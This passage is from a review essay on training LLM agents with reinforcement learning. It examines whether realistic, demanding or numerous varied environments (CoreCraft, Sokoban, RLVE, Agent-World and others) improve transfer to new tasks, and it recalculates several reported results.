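| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

The improvement within CoreCraft is probably real. If each version of the model had tried each of the 150 tasks once, the sampling error in the difference would be roughly five points, less than half the gain. It would be smaller still if the same tasks tended to be hard for both versions. But the test tasks involve the same company, tools, policies and result limits as the training tasks, so an agent that had learned a quirk of CoreCraft's search tool would benefit from it in both sets. The paper calls the test tasks held out, but by the distinctions made earlier, this is a held-in test.

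The outside benchmarks are more informative, but some resemble CoreCraft more than others. τ²-Bench Retail, for example, also involves customer service for a shop. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the last benchmark in the table, ranks agent benchmarks by realism and places BFCL and the original τ-bench at the fully simulated end. Gains on such benchmarks show that skills carry over from a detailed simulation to simpler ones, but not that they carry over to real work.

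Tool Decathlon is the hardest and most varied of these tests. It has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools, and its instructions are often vague. In one task, the agent must update a company's records from job applicants' CVs, working out the format from existing entries and finding out which jobs are still open. The trained model also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training.

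After training in CoreCraft, the agent's attempts grew longer, from an average of 27.9 turns to 33.2. In WebShop, by contrast, reinforcement learning roughly halved the number of steps, while the success rate fell slightly. *The Tool Decathlon* suggests that models often fail its tasks because they stop exploring too soon. The longer attempts are consistent with the agent having learned in CoreCraft to keep searching, which should help on these tasks.

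GLM 4.6's published success rate on Tool Decathlon's e-commerce tasks was 30.3%, and the trained model also scored 30.3% on the e-commerce group in Mehta and colleagues' breakdown. The two papers group most tasks differently, but both e-commerce groups appear to contain 11 tasks. If they are the same tasks, training at a simulated retailer did not improve the model's e-commerce score, and the improvement came from other kinds of work. That would support Mehta and colleagues' claim that the model learned general ways of working and not just facts about retail, although 11 tasks are too few to settle it.

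Mehta and colleagues probably reused the published Tool Decathlon baseline instead of running the untrained model again. Every overall baseline figure they report, including the standard deviation and the number of turns, matches the one published with the benchmark in October 2025. They tested the trained model through the benchmark's private evaluation service, so any difference between the two set-ups would affect the measured gain of 6.8 points.

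### Whether realism caused the gains

Mehta and colleagues did not show that realism mattered, because they did not train the same model in a simplified CoreCraft and compare the results. The simplified version might return complete search results and have no missing dates, while keeping the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the reward the same. If it produced equal gains on outside benchmarks, the realistic details would have contributed nothing measurable. The researchers propose this comparison as future work, with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer kinds of record. They also trained only one model.

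The abstract of a workshop version of *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) attributes the transfer to three design principles: a world built around its tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows. The fuller paper reports only a belief that these properties "are consistent with the observed transfer". This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the experiment didn't vary any of the three.

The rubrics alone could account for part of the gain. If a model passes a task 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal under GRPO if the reward depended only on passing. With partial credit, better failures still earn more than worse ones. A developer could write equally detailed rubrics for an unrealistic environment.

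Practice with the tool format is another possible cause of the improvement. CoreCraft and Tool Decathlon both connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, so the agent already had practice calling tools this way, even though the applications in Tool Decathlon were new to it. Reinforcement learning in almost any environment that used this standard might have brought some of the same improvement.

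The paper also compares the model's behaviour before and after training. In one task, the agent had to find orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. The original model compared dates inconsistently, whereas the trained model excluded earlier orders and applied the time limit correctly. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned general professional patterns rather than "environment-specific shortcuts". The examples show improvement, but they cannot rule out shortcuts, because both versions worked in the same environment. A more direct test would change the result limit, rename the tools or alter the format of the shipment numbers, and check whether the trained model's performance fell more than the original's.

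### Fictional worlds compared with Wikipedia

Research on search agents comes closer to the missing comparison. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to answer questions by searching a collection of articles. One version of the training used real questions about the 2018 version of Wikipedia. The other used questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", and a program generated the articles about these people from templates. Each version had about 55,000 questions and used the same training method and search tool.

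The models improved at answering questions about the real world, even though the fictional world they trained in contained no real facts and little variety of language. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on the harder FRAMES benchmark. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

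Whether real or fictional training data worked better depended on the benchmark. On three older benchmarks based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia, every model scored higher after training on real data. The smaller Qwen model, for example, averaged 56.7 with real data and 52.2 with fictional data. On three benchmarks based on more recent versions of Wikipedia, the advantage of real data shrank for all four models, and both Qwen models did at least as well with fictional data.

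Kabra and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A language model already knows many facts from Wikipedia, so in the real environment it can sometimes answer without searching properly. To measure this, they used two benchmarks with the same underlying questions, one about real entities and the other with invented names. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored about 8 points higher with the real names. Training on real Wikipedia questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training in the fictional world closed it. Remembered facts can change or be unfamiliar while the task stays the same, so relying on them is a shortcut by the definition used here, and in this case the realistic environment encouraged a shortcut that the artificial one prevented.

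The fictional world could produce shortcuts too. In one version, the researchers added conditions to the questions, such as specifying a friend whose hobby is reading. This hurt transfer, although they had expected the extra complexity to help. The agents had learned to paste the whole question into a single search, because a rare hobby often led straight to the right article. They no longer broke questions into steps, a skill the real benchmarks required.

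The experiment is a better test of realism than CoreCraft's, but it tested question answering by models with at most about seven billion parameters rather than office work by a large model. The two kinds of training also differed in difficulty as well as realism. The fictional questions could require chains of up to seven facts, whereas standard benchmarks such as HotpotQA require two to four, so some of the benefit of the fictional world may have come from harder questions.

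## The case for demanding environments over realistic ones

Harder questions may have helped Kabra and colleagues' agents. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and elsewhere, make a broader case for demanding environments. They argue that an agent's performance in other environments depends mainly on how much it must read at each step of training and how long its plans must be, and that an abstract puzzle can be better training than a realistic household environment. CoreCraft's gains fit both this view and the case for realism, because its tasks are realistic as well as demanding.

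The argument matters in practice because a program can easily generate puzzles and set their difficulty directly. There is also reason to expect fewer shortcuts, because a long description forces the agent to ignore irrelevant details and a long task gives a crude rule more chances to fail. But a long description can also contain more misleading cues, so researchers need to test whether agents do learn fewer shortcuts.

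### Training in one environment and testing in the others

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban. The original model had almost no success in WebShop or SciWorld, which would have made any loss there invisible. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models, or checkpoints:

- The WebShop checkpoint had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success there to 34.4%.
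- The fine-tuned checkpoint had 100 steps of trajectory fine-tuning, mostly on expert recordings from SciWorld. The rest of the data came from the WebShop checkpoint's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

From each checkpoint, they ran GRPO for 150 steps in a single environment, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, and then tested the agent in the other environments. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the scores of the last four saved versions. They trained in SciWorld only from the fine-tuned checkpoint, because the other checkpoint never learned to succeed there.

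The table gives success rates in percent. Scores in parentheses are held-in, calculated from the starting score and the reported gain.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop checkpoint | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| WebShop checkpoint | ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| WebShop checkpoint | WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
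| WebShop checkpoint | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

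Training in an environment raised the score there by at least 20 points every time. It lowered 16 of the 18 scores in other environments and raised the other two by at most 1.5 points. Some losses were large. Training the WebShop checkpoint in ALFWorld, for example, cut its WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.2%. In this experiment, an environment that "generalises better" is therefore one that lowers scores in other environments less.

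This applies to the paper's best-known example, that training on Sokoban generalises better to SciWorld than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. The model scored 13.0% on SciWorld after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after ALFWorld, but it had scored 18.0% before either kind of training. Training on WebShop, which has real product listings, led to a score of 13.8%, slightly higher than Sokoban's.

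### Measuring how demanding an environment is

Liu and colleagues identified two properties that might explain which environments did less damage. State information richness is the amount of information in what the agent reads, which they approximated by its average number of characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to work out a plan with several steps, which they approximated by average trajectory length. They measured both over 128 attempts per environment by the fine-tuned checkpoint, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt, and counted every failed attempt as 50 steps long.

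They compared the environments with a ranking score. For each test environment, they ranked the agents trained elsewhere from best to worst, treating differences under half a point as ties, then added up each agent's ranks, so a lower total is better. The last column below shows the average change in the other three environments, calculated from the success rates above.

| Training environment | Characters | Trajectory length | Ranking score, fine-tuned checkpoint | Ranking score, both checkpoints | Average change elsewhere, fine-tuned checkpoint |
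|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | – | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 7 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 10 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 10 | −6.7 points |

SciWorld and Sokoban have high values on both measures, while ALFWorld has short descriptions and WebShop has short trajectories. Ranks and losses agree for the fine-tuned checkpoint but not for the WebShop checkpoint, where Sokoban training caused the largest average loss, 12.4 points, compared with 8.9 for ALFWorld and 7.4 for WebShop. Part of the reason is that the other two agents were tested on Sokoban, where the model had scored only 12.5% before this training, so their scores could not fall far. Ranking within each test avoids this problem but leaves only one direct comparison between Sokoban and ALFWorld from that checkpoint. Their WebShop scores were nearly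 equal, at 15.0% and 15.2%, so Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld comes entirely from the fine-tuned checkpoint.

With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same order. Each measure also mainly separates one environment from the rest, ALFWorld for character count and WebShop for trajectory length. ALFWorld and Sokoban differ by only two steps in trajectory length. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

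Trajectory length also reflects failure as well as planning. If the model solved Sokoban at its usual rate of 14%, failed attempts alone would contribute about 43 of the 44 steps. An environment with confusing commands but simple tasks could produce trajectories just as long. Sokoban attempts during training ended after at most 15 steps, while ALFWorld attempts could last 50, so the 44 steps describe how the model behaves under a more generous limit than in Sokoban training.

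The character count has a similar problem. A list of all 36 cells on a six-by-six Sokoban board would take about 540 characters, so the figure of 3,114 must include other text. The paper's sample Sokoban prompt is roughly 3,000 characters long, and the current board takes up about 400 of them. Most of the rest is rules, instructions and the previous board. SciWorld's sample prompt includes a worked example about boiling water. An agent does not have to search through fixed rules again at every step, so the count is a poor guide to how much new information it must process.

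### Longer runs in Sokoban and SciWorld

A simpler explanation for the losses is that an agent forgets more when it learns more. From the fine-tuned checkpoint, ALFWorld training produced the largest held-in gain, 60.6 points, and the largest losses elsewhere. SciWorld training produced the smallest gain and the smallest losses. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban runs to 300 steps and extended the SciWorld runs to 240.

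In Sokoban, the held-in gain rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7. In SciWorld, the gain rose from 20.2 to 41.8 points and the average loss from 2.2 to 4.0. More learning brought more loss, but it does not account for the whole difference between environments.

The longer runs undermine the SciWorld example. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the agent scored 9.7% in SciWorld, about the same as the 10.0% after ALFWorld training. Sokoban's remaining advantage over ALFWorld came from WebShop, where the agent scored 36.9% after Sokoban training and 30.5% after ALFWorld training.

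Comparing agents at equal KL divergence from the original model may be a better control than matching their held-in gains. KL divergence measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the model's outputs, and *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that it predicts forgetting. Two agents with the same gain could have diverged from the original by different amounts. Matching divergence would show more clearly whether Sokoban itself protects other skills or simply takes less change to learn.

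### Adding irrelevant text

Comparing whole environments cannot isolate the effect of one property, so Liu and colleagues also changed the observations within an environment. A program inserts short pieces of irrelevant text into the observations before the agent reads them. The task, the available actions and the reward stay the same.

The inserted text suits each environment:

- In ALFWorld, it describes extra household objects, such as a dusty mug near the sink.
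- In WebShop, it consists of advertisements, trivial product facts and listings marked as unsuitable or impossible to select.
- In Sokoban, it lists objects outside the board, such as a pile of rubble behind a wall, and labels them unreachable.

The researchers recommend increasing the amount of added text until held-in performance drops noticeably. They found that too little had no clear effect and too much made the tasks hard to learn. In ALFWorld, they added about 25 sentences to observations in runs from the WebShop checkpoint and 16 in runs from the fine-tuned one. They added eight lines to Sokoban boards, and one fact and one advertisement to WebShop product pages. The paper's main section says the extra text was added to half the trajectories, but according to the settings in the appendix, this was true only of runs from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Runs from the WebShop checkpoint included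 it in every trajectory.

The paper summarises the effect as a percentage change in the combined score on the test environments:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum (\text{score with added text} - \text{score without})}{\sum \text{score without}} \times 100\%$$

The next table shows success rates after ordinary training and after training with added text, along with the percentage the paper reports and the one its formula gives.

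| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Reported change | Recalculated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop checkpoint | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – | +32.6% | +19.9% |
| WebShop checkpoint | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – | +35.5% | +22.0% |
| WebShop checkpoint | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – | +42.5% | +29.6% |
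| Fine-tuned checkpoint | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 | +7.0% | +7.0% |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 | +33.4% | +33.4% |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 | +5.7% | +5.7% |

All three percentages for the WebShop checkpoint are higher than the scores support, while those for the fine-tuned checkpoint are correct. The abstract published for the ICLR 2026 conference repeats the conclusion without percentages. The smaller figures still favour the method, with 11 of the 15 scores rising, three falling and one staying the same. Two of the falls were in Sokoban, from 14.0% to 11.2% and from 12.8% to 11.0%, leaving both scores below the model's 12.5% before training. Held-in gains changed little, and the largest reduction was four points.

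The added text recovered roughly half of the largest losses. For example, Sokoban training cut the WebShop checkpoint's success in WebShop by 19.4 points, and the added text restored 9.8. But only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting value. The fine-tuned checkpoint's ALFWorld score rose from 21.9% to 25.8% after WebShop training.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments, because each pair of runs differs only in the added text. But the extra volume of information may not explain the improvement. From the fine-tuned checkpoint, 16 extra sentences in ALFWorld raised the combined score by 3.5 points, while a few small additions in WebShop raised it by 13.3. If volume were the cause, ALFWorld should have benefited most, since its observations are the shortest and received the most extra text. The inserted text also varied between observations, which may have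 discouraged the agent from relying on fixed wording or positions. Adding the same long passage to every observation would separate the two explanations, because it would increase volume without adding variety.

### Reasoning and earlier fine-tuning

In the runs described so far, the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated some of the training without this step. Removing it did not consistently lower held-in performance, but it did lower performance in the other environments. They conclude that explicit reasoning is essential for preserving skills in new environments. A developer who looked only at held-in scores might therefore remove the reasoning to save computation and not notice the decline elsewhere.

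One possible explanation is that an agent trained without reasoning learns direct links between familiar observations and actions, which resemble shortcuts. However, the comparison removed reasoning during testing as well as training. Even before training, the model might do worse in an unfamiliar environment if it could not reason first, so what the agent learned may not explain all of the loss. Testing the starting checkpoints with and without reasoning would provide a baseline for checking this.

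Earlier fine-tuning had mixed effects, but it protected skills in the environments its data covered. Sokoban training reduced WebShop success by 56% from the WebShop checkpoint, but by only 11% from the fine-tuned one. WebShop training reduced ALFWorld success by 58% from the WebShop checkpoint and 22% from the fine-tuned one. WebShop supplied only about 4% of the fine-tuning examples, so a small amount of data may be enough to protect a skill.

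The effect reversed on Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. ALFWorld training raised the WebShop checkpoint's Sokoban score from 12.5% to 14.0% but lowered the fine-tuned checkpoint's from 14.1% to 9.8%. WebShop training produced a similar contrast. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the skills it covers and leaves others more vulnerable, and recommend broad data when the eventual use is unknown. The evidence for greater vulnerability comes from only two comparisons in one environment, with changes of about five points at most.

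The paper also gives conflicting figures for WebShop success after ALFWorld training. Its main results report 15.2% and 30.5% for the two checkpoints, while its analysis of fine-tuning uses 10.8% and 17.8%. Fine-tuning appears protective with either pair, but the size of the benefit differs considerably.

### Forgetting or shortcuts

The losses could have come from forgetting, shortcuts or both. Much of the WebShop loss looks like forgetting, because the WebShop checkpoint had acquired nearly all of its ability there in the previous 20 steps of training. ALFWorld training cut its WebShop success to 15.2%, which was still far better than the original model's. Fine-tuning on the model's own attempts also suggests forgetting. Liu and colleagues did not select those attempts for success, so the attempts probably taught the model little that was new, but training on them helped it keep what it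 could already do.

This history also affects which environments count as held-out. Both checkpoints had already trained on WebShop data, and the fine-tuned one had also trained on ALFWorld and SciWorld data, so Sokoban was its only entirely new test. Most of the experiment therefore measures how well an agent retains earlier training rather than how well it handles an unfamiliar environment.

Other research confirms that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, though usually less than imitation does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. It attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own outputs, which fits the protection Liu and colleagues obtained from the WebShop checkpoint's own attempts. *RL's Razor* also found less forgetting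 with reinforcement learning, but it counts any drop on unrelated benchmarks as forgetting, which would include a drop caused by a shortcut.

Agents can also lose abilities in their training environment. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved versions of a three-billion-parameter model throughout GRPO training in five domains. In every domain, the best single version failed some tasks that at least one other version had solved. A shortcut specific to the training environment would not easily explain this, since the cues it relies on were still present. However, chance explains some of the gap, because a version that solves a task half the time will sometimes fail it in a single test.

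An agent may also retain a skill even when its score falls. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which had largely lost its ability to use tools after training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and further reinforcement learning. Training it on only 100 recorded attempts at using tools in mathematical proofs substantially improved its general function calling on BFCL. The agent trained in ALFWorld could be tested in a similar way. If it regained its WebShop score in far fewer than 20 steps, most of the skill had probably survived.

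An action that looks like a shortcut can have another explanation. In a sample WebShop step from Liu and colleagues' paper, the model reasons that none of the listed products matches the request, then opens the first one, whose page it has just left. It may have learned the rule "open the first result", or it may have been badly following the prompt, which tells it to prefer products on the current page to the next page. Reordering the results and comparing the agent's choices before and after training would be more informative.

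### Other tests of puzzle training

Other experiments support the idea that puzzles can help, but their results differ from those of Liu and colleagues on the usual direction of transfer. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sokoban boards and raised its WebShop score from 7.0 to 19.1. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since this model had no earlier WebShop training to forget. The same training lowered its score on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, from 25.0 to 17.5. Training on Tetris with a four-by-four board and two kinds of piece raised the WebShop score to 13.4. Because this game is so simple, part of both gains may have come from practice at acting over several turns. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also found mostly positive transfer, in a set of environments that a later section examines.

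*CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 separately on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving blocked cars. All three games require planning, but training on them had different effects. Before this training, the model succeeded in 30.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of WebShop tasks. After GRPO training on Sokoban, these figures were 31.5% and 20.4%, and after Minesweeper they were 22.3% and 14.0%.

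The researchers then added feedback on individual moves, using a program that can solve the puzzle from any position. It compares how many steps the solution needs before and after each move, so a useful move earns credit, a wasted move earns none and a harmful one loses credit. With this feedback, average success across the three puzzles rose from 27.2% under GRPO to 37.9% in ALFWorld, and from 17.5% to 22.7% in WebShop.

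The training algorithm mattered even when the model received feedback only on the final result. After training on Rush Hour, the model completed 18.6% of ALFWorld tasks with DAPO and 40.0% with GSPO, both variants of GRPO. The puzzle was the same in both cases, so its reading and planning demands cannot explain the difference.

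## The case for many varied environments

Liu and colleagues trained each agent in a single environment, which usually made it perform worse in others. A common alternative is to train one agent in dozens, hundreds or thousands of environments, so that a rule suited to only one of them rarely earns reward. Proponents of this approach think the number and variety of environments matter more than the quality of any one. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that training in worlds where tools, rules and feedback stay fixed causes agents to fail when any of these changes, and that more experience in the same world cannot solve the problem.

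### More tasks or more environments

Developers can give an agent more practice by adding trajectories, tasks or environments, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish by what changes. In a mock shop, recording more purchases for the same requests adds trajectories, while writing new requests or changing the stock adds tasks under the same rules. A new environment must differ in its rules, tools, observations or feedback. An example is a booking site where seats sell out while the agent is choosing.

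To judge whether two environments $E$ and $E'$ really differ, they propose comparing what an agent would experience in each:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The supremum over $\pi$ gives the largest difference that any way of acting can reveal. If the distance is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart, even if their code has nothing in common.

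This measure stops a developer from counting copies as variety, but it does not show whether a shortcut still works. Two shops with different tools and pages are far apart by this measure even if picking the first product works in both. A change that breaks a shortcut may also count only as a new task, not a new environment, because Zhang and colleagues treat starting conditions as part of the task. Langosco and colleagues prevented most of the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin, which only adds tasks under Zhang and colleagues' definitions.

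Adding more tasks of the same kind can have limited benefit. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems, and the larger set brought little extra benefit. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the smaller set, with no increase in training, beat the larger set on most coding measures. Synthetic problems inspired by random code also worked better than equally difficult ones inspired by solutions to the existing problems, so variety helped even without new rules or tools.

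### From one environment to 256

The best-controlled evidence for adding environments comes from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a path through a graph, and checks the answers. Each program can generate any number of problems, so they could change the number of environments without running short of data.

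Researchers set aside 50 environments at random and trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments. Each set included all the smaller ones, and the rest of the training set-up was the same for every set. For all four models, larger sets led to higher accuracy on 2,500 problems from the held-out environments.

The result shows that variety can matter separately from the amount of data. But each problem requires only a single final answer, so the models never had to act, read a result and act again. The test environments also came from the same collection as the training ones. A training set of 256 environments is more likely than a set of four to include a problem closely resembling any given test problem, so the gain may reflect wider coverage as well as more general reasoning.

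Training on all 400 environments raised the average score of ProRL-1.5B-v2 by 3.37 points across six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks written by other researchers. The model had stopped improving on its original training data, and continuing that training added only 0.49 points with more than three times the computation. The two training runs also differed in the type of problem, not just the number of environments.

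Each environment in this study also adjusts its own difficulty. Training starts with the easiest problems. Once the model correctly answers at least 90% of problems at the current top level, the program adds a harder level, and eventually drops the easiest levels. This keeps more of the practice useful because GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. Zeng and colleagues trained the same models with difficulty drawn evenly from levels 0 to 20 in every environment, and the results were consistently worse. A large collection of environments with poorly chosen difficulty could therefore make variety look less useful than it is.

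### From no environments to 1,978

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built environments closer to office software. They took themes from tool-server specifications, tool documentation and industry product plans. AI agents then collected matching data from the web and wrote tools to read and change it. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

The study compared agents trained with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. It tested them on database work, web search, function calls over several turns, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and most of the gain came before 500 environments.

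The 18.4% figure is the average of the paper's scores for the original Qwen3-8B model, so the 20.1-point rise includes the benefit of being trained at all and cannot be credited to variety alone. About half of the rise came from web search, where the score went from 7.0% to 47.0%.

It is also unclear whether the agents received equal amounts of training, because Dong and colleagues do not give the number of tasks or training steps for each agent when they describe the comparison. Their full method uses about 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, or 2.5 per environment. At that rate, ten environments would supply about 25 tasks, fewer than the 32 in a single training step. Unlike that design, giving each agent 5,000 tasks, or 500 per environment for the agent trained on ten, would isolate the effect of variety.

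Scores rose further when new tasks targeted the model's weaknesses. After training, another agent examined the failures, identified the environments where the model did poorly and guided the creation of new tasks for them. Two rounds of this raised the database score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5% to 38.1%. The comparison lacks a model given the same amount of untargeted practice, so some of that gain may have come from longer training.

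### Smaller gains from later environments

Two other projects found that gains slow down as environments are added, but neither gives a clean estimate of when. For *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments with an average of about 19 tools each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on trajectories from growing numbers of environments and found the largest improvement between 0 (no training) and 20. They drew each set from one fixed collection of trajectories, so agents trained on more environments also had more examples to copy.

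In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments. BFCL scores on multi-turn tasks rose with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

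Xu and colleagues' comparison with other projects is better evidence that the number of environments alone is a poor guide to performance. Qwen3-8B originally averaged 29.2 across four benchmarks. It averaged 33.4 after training with their 85 environments, 32.7 with EnvScaler's 191, and 28.7 with the 526 in AWM, another generated collection. The projects also differed in their tasks and training methods, so the ranking does not show that fewer environments are better.

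Song and colleagues also tested whether training environments need to resemble the test. They compared the topics and tool descriptions of their environments with those in BFCL, then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. The two agents scored about the same on tasks with several turns, and both scored much higher than the original model, which got 25.4%. Matching topics therefore cannot explain most of the gain. But even the agent trained on the least similar half practiced calling tools and reading structured results, because the same process generated all the environments. Both agents were also imitating a stronger model, and could have learned its general habits from either half.

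### When more environments lowered performance

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which performance did not rise steadily with the number of training environments and sometimes fell. The researchers assembled 200 multimodal environments, which present information in images as well as text, including mazes, board games and graph problems. They set aside 30 for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images, on nested sets of the others. Every run used GRPO and 7,680 training samples.

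When the total number of training samples is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer samples for each one. With 7,680 samples, 20 environments get 384 each and 160 get 48. To check whether this caused the problem, the researchers ran a second experiment with 256 samples per environment, so total training grew with the number of environments.

Held-out success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the larger set came with more than two and a half times as much training. Held-in success peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Too little practice per environment cannot explain these declines. However, each set contained the previous one, so the experiment tested only one order of adding environments. A few harmful environments added after the sixtieth could have produced the same result.

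### Text, images and conflicting updates

Zhu and colleagues tested whether images made mixed training harder. They made text and image versions of six environments, including Sudoku, counting rectangles and rotating a grid of numbers. For each format, they trained one specialist model per environment and one mixed model on all six. With text, the specialists averaged 70.4% and the mixed model 69.5%, a relative drop of 1.3%. With images, the specialists averaged 48.4% and the mixed model 43.2%, a relative drop of 10.7%.

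These losses are 0.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Sudoku accounts for nearly half of the loss with images, falling from 72.9% to 59.1%. The mixed model was still far better than the original, which averaged 22.1% with images. Every run used the same number of samples, so the mixed model had only about a sixth as much practice in each environment as the specialists. Some of the loss may therefore come from image tasks needing more practice rather than from the environments interfering with one another.

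The specialists' results in the other environments also look less bad than the averages. With images, training in one environment raised the score in another in 21 of 30 cases, and the largest loss was 2.9 points. With text, it helped in 24 cases, but the largest loss was 5.5 points. Training in a related environment can evidently substitute for training in the tested one. With images, training on rotating grids raised the score on reading them in a spiral by 27.0 points, slightly more than training on the spiral task itself.

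Zhu and colleagues looked for interference in the gradients. A gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which training on environment $i$ would change the model's parameters to increase its reward there. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ in that direction, its expected reward $J_j$ in another environment changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_j \approx \eta \, g_i \cdot g_j$$

A negative product means that an update for one environment hurts the other. The researchers used cosine similarity, which divides the product by the lengths of the two gradients to compare only their directions. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. With images, the similarities were more extreme, and several were strongly negative.

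An environment that conflicts with others can still be worth keeping. In the invented shop, the original tasks reward "click the first result", while added tasks with results in random order discourage it. The gradients from the two sets of tasks would partly conflict, which would help remove the shortcut. A developer who kept only environments that agreed could end up with a collection in which the same shortcut always worked.

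### Choosing environments by what they teach

To apply their selection rule, Ability-aware Environment Selection, Zhu and colleagues first identified the abilities that each environment uses. They collected 40 attempts per environment, half from Qwen3-VL-4B and half from the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5 divided the attempts into steps, such as "identifying the target position", and grouped similar steps into 72 core abilities across the 200 environments.

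The rule then adds one environment at a time. For a candidate $e$ and the set $S$ chosen so far, it computes

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{new abilities} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}$$

The first term is the total of the abilities that $e$ would add, with core abilities weighted more heavily than incidental ones. Redundancy is the similarity between the abilities used in $e$ and those used in the closest environment already in $S$. Conflict is the strongest opposition between the gradient of $e$ and that of any environment in $S$, or zero if there is none. All three terms have equal weight. The rule repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest gain, and it covered all 72 core abilities with 30 environments.

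The table gives held-out scores for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Single-turn scores are success rates for tasks that need one answer. Multi-turn scores, which matter most for agents, are rewards on a standard scale. The last row gives scores after adding the staged training described below.

| Training environments | Number | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
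| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
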